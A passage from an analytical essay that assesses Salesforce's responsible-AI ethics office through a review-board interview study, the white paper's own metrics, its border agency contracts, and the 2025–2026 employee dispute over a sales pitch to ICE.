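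The most useful outside reading is Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort's *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). They cite the white paper once, along with pages from DeepMind, Adobe and the US agency that runs Medicare, as evidence that a few organisations have published details of how they govern AI internally. They don't discuss whether Salesforce's approach works, but they note that some technology companies announced teams to do this work "to great fanfare" and later dismantled them. Salesforce has avoided that so far, since Goldman and Kathy Baxter still hold senior posts there.

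### What practitioners said about review boards

The study provides a comparison for Salesforce. Its three researchers, all at a non-profit research institute, contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. They looked for people who build, use or check AI systems and avoided executives and marketing staff, who might know about a governance programme without having been through it. They also promised anonymity and did not record anyone's employer. These choices gave the study a distance from the interviewees' employers that the white paper did not have from Salesforce.

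Eight of the 17 worked at organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms or AI: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five of the boards could approve or stop a system. The other three, including the only one in technology, had no decision-making power. Salesforce's advisory council most resembles those three, but only loosely, because it mostly considers rules for customers, while the eight boards review particular systems. At Salesforce, the Trusted AI Review now does that job.

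Almost nobody could define success for their board. Four people in health and finance said their organisations tracked measures such as the number of reviews and approvals, but none could say what number would be good. One health board counted problems caught before deployment. One finance board relied on the absence of public failures, which could also be the result of luck.

Money was the most common difficulty. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described a tension between responsible AI and profit, though the interview script included a question about money only for people who had already raised it. Seven said colleagues saw governance as a loss because it slowed development. Three worried that responsible AI jobs would be vulnerable in a downturn. Two, from health and finance, disagreed, saying their organisations would not compromise even when governance was expensive.

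The World Economic Forum white paper does not mention this conflict. It acknowledges that the work takes time and resources, then concludes that ethical steps "can be part of how companies win". Baxter's warning about "radio silence" from overstretched colleagues suggests that Salesforce's ethics staff faced the same problem. A company planning to copy the programme would want to know how the staff dealt with it.

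Salesforce does better on the two things interviewees most often thought necessary. Ten mentioned fitting AI governance into an organisation's existing processes, and six mentioned support from leaders. Salesforce added ethics questions to its engineers' existing checklists and ethics goals to the V2MOM, and Benioff backed the office from the start. It was also ahead on training, which only one interviewee's employer was developing.

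The sample is small and hand-picked, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. Technical staff at a large company may not know what happens in other departments. The interviews also took place before the US executive order on AI of October 2023 and the political agreement on the EU's AI Act that December. More fundamentally, the researchers asked people about their boards but did not measure what the boards achieved, so the study can't show that a board with a veto prevents more harm than one without.

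### What the white paper counts

The white paper has the same trouble with measuring success. Its main figures for the ethics programme are these:

- 4,900 employees attended an ethics session over two years.
- More than 14,000 received the ethics team's newsletter.
- More than 1,300 belonged to its Slack channel.

The ethics session is part of a boot camp that is compulsory for new staff in technology, marketing and product jobs, so the first figure mostly reflects how many such people Salesforce hired. The second counts recipients, who may not have read what they were sent. The Slack figure is a little more informative if people chose to join, but it is only about 4% of the 30,000 employees Salesforce had in 2018, and a smaller share of its workforce in 2022.

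Reach does matter, because an employee who has never heard of the ethics office won't bring it a problem, and seven of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to educate staff about their policies. But the white paper suggests better measures. It describes the ability to reduce risks early as a key sign of success, and expresses the hope that teams with doubts will ask for a consultation before going ahead. Salesforce could have counted those consultations and the products that changed as a result. The paper doesn't report how many products were reviewed, changed or stopped, and the only changes it counts are the thousands of replaced terms.

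Another figure in the paper is probably wrong. According to the paper, Salesforce's employees have volunteered 70 million hours since the company was founded in 1999, under a pledge to give 1% of its time, product and resources to good causes. Even if Salesforce had employed 30,000 people in each of those 23 years, which is generous because it was far smaller for most of them, each person would have had to volunteer about 100 hours a year. One percent of a 2,000-hour working year is 20 hours. A misplaced zero would explain the discrepancy, since 7 million hours comes to about ten hours per person a year. The figure is unrelated to the ethics office, but a mistake of that size would suggest that nobody checked the company's numbers very closely.

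The lead authors have a reply to this kind of criticism. They offer the series as shared experience, not as a set of model companies, and write that "perfection isn't a prerequisite" for taking part. This is a fair defence of the practical material, because another company can use the five questions or the decision tree for the word "master" without proof that Salesforce behaves well.

It is a weaker defence of the paper's conclusion, which treats Salesforce's continuing fame as evidence that ethical steps help a company win customers and public approval. Salesforce was famous before it had an ethics office. The conclusion needs evidence that the office made a difference, and the attendance figures don't provide any.

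### What became of the border contract

The white paper mentions Salesforce's "ongoing contract" with US Customs and Border Protection but does not say whether the contract was still running in 2022. Later records show that the agency kept using Salesforce's software and spent far more on it.

When Salesforce (2018) announced the deal on 6 March that year, it said the agency would use its products to modernise recruiting "from hire to retire" and to "manage border activities", the phrase that worried staff in June. Benioff refused to reconsider, but on the day of his memo Salesforce pledged $1 million to help the families, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018).

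The most detailed account of what followed comes from the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns for migrants' rights. AFSC traces the dispute to an $836,000 contract that the agency had awarded to a contractor for planning, training and testing. Later in 2018 the agency bought more than $48 million worth of Salesforce licences. AFSC is not neutral, but purchasing records on HigherGov, a commercial database of US government contracts, also show the agency paying for Salesforce work years later.

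| Date | What the border agency bought or planned | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| March 2018 | Planning, training and testing | Agility Technologies | $836,000 |
| Later in 2018 | Software licences | Salesforce | Over $48 million |
| 2018 to June 2021 | Salesforce products and services, apart from the immigration portal described below | Largely contractors | $100.7 million |
| April 2023 | One year of support for its Salesforce "Center of Innovation" | Steampunk | Up to $5.3 million |
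| August 2024 | Support services, later extended to September 2026 | Steampunk | Up to $6.5 million |
| November 2025 (forecast) | Technical services until March 2029 | Not yet chosen | $10–20 million |

The first two amounts are probably part of the third. Some of the money paid contractors such as Steampunk and Accenture to build and maintain applications, so the totals are not Salesforce's income. The last row is a planned purchase. According to the forecast in HigherGov's *Enterprise Cloud Customer Relationship Management Platform (ECCRMP)*, the agency means to "continue to procure Salesforce technical services" and has a growing backlog of requests for applications. The records don't show what happened to the original 2018 agreement, but by late 2025 the agency was planning to use the software for several more years.

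According to AFSC, the consulting firm Deloitte used Salesforce's platform to build the border agency's Unified Immigration Portal, on which work began in 2019. The portal lets the agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and several other parts of government share information about people as they move through the immigration system. In February 2021 the US Government Accountability Office reported that officials used it to track unaccompanied children from apprehension to their referral and placement in shelters.

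Benioff's 2018 defence of the contract is hard to extend to a system that holds records of the migrants themselves. An official who knows where a child is can reunite a family as well as enforce the law, so the portal isn't plainly harmful. It is a good test of the ethics office's first question, about how directly a use of the technology leads to harm. The white paper came out three years after work on the portal began and doesn't mention it.

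### The offer to ICE

In October 2025 The New York Times obtained internal documents about Salesforce's attempts to win work from ICE, the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States. A five-page memo dated 26 August explained how the company could help ICE hire 10,000 officers and agents "expeditiously", according to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*. A spreadsheet listed possible contracts, and a presentation described how AI could analyse reports to the agency's tip line and strengthen investigations. The documents do not show that ICE bought anything.

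Salesforce replied that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations, and that Microsoft, IBM and the data company Palantir had contracts with ICE. The comparison with other companies answers one of the ethics office's five questions, but not the ones about harm.

The recruiting offer looks much like the 2018 contract, and Benioff could defend it in the same way. But ICE wanted to nearly triple its workforce, so hiring was central to the deportation campaign. Analysing tips is even closer to enforcement, because a tip may lead officers to a particular person.

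Employees began circulating petitions that October. Some urged Salesforce to cut ties with ICE, while others concerned the deployment of the National Guard to San Francisco, which Benioff had publicly suggested before apologising. The dispute grew in February 2026, when Benioff joked to international employees at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building monitoring them. HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that more than 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking him to end business with ICE. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) describes the demand as cancelling all "potential business" with the agency, which fits better because no sale has been confirmed.

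That is more than twice the number who signed in 2018, although the company had also grown. The new signatories could appeal to rules that didn't exist then. According to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*, they warned that ICE might use Agentforce, Salesforce's software for AI agents, to automate work such as handling tips, and that this could violate the company's policies on ethical and humane use.

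It is less clear that the published rules support them. The detention-centre ban doesn't cover a government agency. The AI policy requires a human to make the final decision in serious matters. That would probably stop an AI agent from ordering an arrest based on a tip, but probably not from sorting the tips first, even though the sorting could determine whose name an officer sees.

According to the white paper, a central office could help employees "continue playing an active role in Salesforce's decision-making". But the 2026 letter cites "recent press reports" about the offer to ICE, so at least some of the signatories seem to have learned of it from the news. The white paper doesn't promise that hard questions would stop, and a company can consult its staff properly and still decide against them. Many people would also think it reasonable to sell software to a lawful government agency.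 But an outsider can't tell whether the ethics office had any say. Neither the Washington Examiner nor HR Brew mentions a review by the office or its advisory council, though one may have taken place privately. The US government is Salesforce's biggest customer, so the conflict between ethics and revenue would be unusually strong here.

Salesforce did not respond to HR Brew's request for comment. Christine Haskell, a former senior director at the company, told HR Brew that vague statements usually backfire in such disputes and that employees need to be able to point to something that has changed. Robin Washington, Salesforce's president, told a staff meeting that leaders were listening and "appropriately adjusting", according to *Salesforce president says company is 'appropriately adjusting' after Marc Benioff's ICE jokes*, a summary on the news aggregator Briefly. The quoted remarks are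 about Benioff's joke and don't address whether Salesforce would sell to ICE.
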